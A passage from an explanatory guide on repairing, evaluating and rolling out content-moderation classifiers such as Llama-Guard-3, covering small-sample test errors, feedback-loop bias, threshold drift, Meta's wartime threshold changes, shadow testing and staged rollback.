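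The small 300-item test also wrongly indicated, at least once, that repair had failed. In one episode, refitting the probes failed 13 times, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3 itself. This raised its recall by about six points but made it block too many harmless items in four of five training runs. With refitted probes added, none of the five runs had this problem. But on a larger set of 2,820 items, the original classifier also met the standard, even without probes. The repeated failures had come from the test's small size, and the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

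In these tests, between 16% and 20% of the items were violations. If only 1 in 1,000 items were a violation, a random sample of 300 would contain none 74% of the time, and an operator would need to label about 47,000 items to find as many violations as these tests included. The operator would have to find violations in other ways, such as stratified sampling, and set a far stricter limit on wrongful blocks than five extra points.

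The shifts were also simpler than real ones. Each added a single existing category to recorded, single-turn English exchanges at a steadily increasing rate, and nobody was trying to get past the filter. When the researchers added several categories in succession, the last one raised no alarm in two of the five sequences, because earlier categories had become part of the monitor's baseline.

Another limitation is that the method learns to match labels made by GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. Agreement with human labels improved in four of the six combinations and fell in two, in one case from 98.7% to 95.7%. Some of that fall may be due to the added clause, which the human annotators might not have applied. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, so customers who use a classifier through another company's service usually can't adopt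 it.

### How repairs go wrong

The easiest training data to collect are the items the old filter flagged, since people have already reviewed them. Suppose there are 500 threats in plain words and 500 in coded slang, and the old filter catches 475 and 200. If the developers take their examples of threats from the flagged items, only about 30% will be in slang, although the real share is half. If they also treat everything the filter passed as harmless, the 300 coded threats it missed will go into the training data as harmless examples, and the next filter will probably catch even fewer coded threats.

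*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same loop in software that suggests products or videos, where only recommended items get feedback. Adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data hides the problem. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment in which an image-recognition model was repeatedly retrained on a growing dataset that contained too many dogs. The model's bias towards answering "dog" grew more when it had labelled a larger share of the new images itself. Training on a model's own labels can still work when they are accurate enough, as it did for the jailbreak detector that improved with weekly retraining. Operators can check whether the loop is doing harm by having people label a random sample of the items the filter passed.

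Another mistake is to fit a threshold to one unusual day. Suppose the operator chooses a threshold that gives 50% precision on a day when prevalence is five times its normal level. When prevalence returns to normal, precision at that threshold will drop to about 17%, so an emergency threshold needs an end date.

After the attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its classifier thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza under four policies. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike in Gaza in November. Meta's software removed the video, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had given the video a high confidence score. Meta later restored it with a warning screen. The Board said the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal, but a score that high might have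 led to removal under the old threshold too. Using the same classifier to judge the appeal made the error harder to correct. Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but had not raised them again by 11 December.

An overall improvement can hide a serious loss in one category. Suppose a test contains 900 spam messages and 100 threats, and the old filter catches 80% of each. A new version catches 88% of the spam but only 50% of the threats. Overall recall rises from 80% to 84%, although the filter now misses 50 threats instead of 20. The operator should set a minimum recall for each serious category before seeing the results, and make sure the test contains enough violations in each of those categories to check it.

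Reusing a test set too often also produces improvements that aren't real. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a filter on the same 200 violations, and every version has a true recall of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 94% on average, just by chance. The real effect would be smaller because versions of one filter tend to make similar errors. It still grows as developers try more versions. They can avoid this inflated score by keeping a separate test set for the final choice and replacing that set after it has influenced a decision.

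### Releasing the repaired filter

A repaired filter should first run in shadow deployment while the old one continues to make the decisions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes setting the criteria for its shadow test before seeing the data. It also describes fixing the rule that misfired on star ratings, adding a check for that error, and repeating the offline test to confirm that the fix hadn't broken anything else. A shadow test should cover at least a full week, and longer if the traffic has monthly or seasonal patterns.

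Because a shadow test can't show how people will try to evade a filter, Cunningham and colleagues also organised more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their own filter. No attacker found a single method that reliably drew detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

During the shadow test, reviewers can compare the old and new filters on the same items. They should also label a sample of items that both passed, to look for violations that both missed.

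The new filter can then take over for, for example, 1% of accounts, followed by 10%, 50% and all of them. It is better to divide traffic by account than by message, because someone whose message was blocked could otherwise resend it and reach the other filter. On a service with a million items a day, the first stage would cover about 10,000 items a day, with about 19 flags and 10 violations among them. This is enough to notice a fault that triples the number of flags, but not a ten-point fall in recall. The early stages are mainly for catching faults and seeing how users respond to being blocked.

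An operator can also introduce a filter gradually by limiting what it may decide. *SIRF* describes an industrial system that left unclear cases under the old restrictions. The new model released a number of good items equal to about 20% of the old system's false positives. *SIRF* reports that the model kept its high precision over several months in use, but gives no absolute numbers or confidence intervals.

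Before releasing a new filter, the operator should decide what would trigger a rollback to the old one, such as a doubling of the flag rate or a drop in coverage on any route. The operator also has to keep the old classifier, its threshold and its software ready to run. If the filter uses a probe on a chat model's internal state and the chat model has changed too, the operator may have to roll back both.

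A rollback also doesn't undo the decisions the new filter has made. The operator needs a record of those decisions to restore posts and accounts, and can limit the damage by delaying penalties that are hard to reverse. During the 2023 conflict, Meta withheld the usual "strikes" against accounts when its software removed videos that matched ones already judged to break the rules.

The operator should keep the old filter running in shadow mode for some weeks after the new one takes over. Traffic may have changed since the old filter last made decisions, so the operator needs to know how the old filter performs on current traffic before relying on it again.
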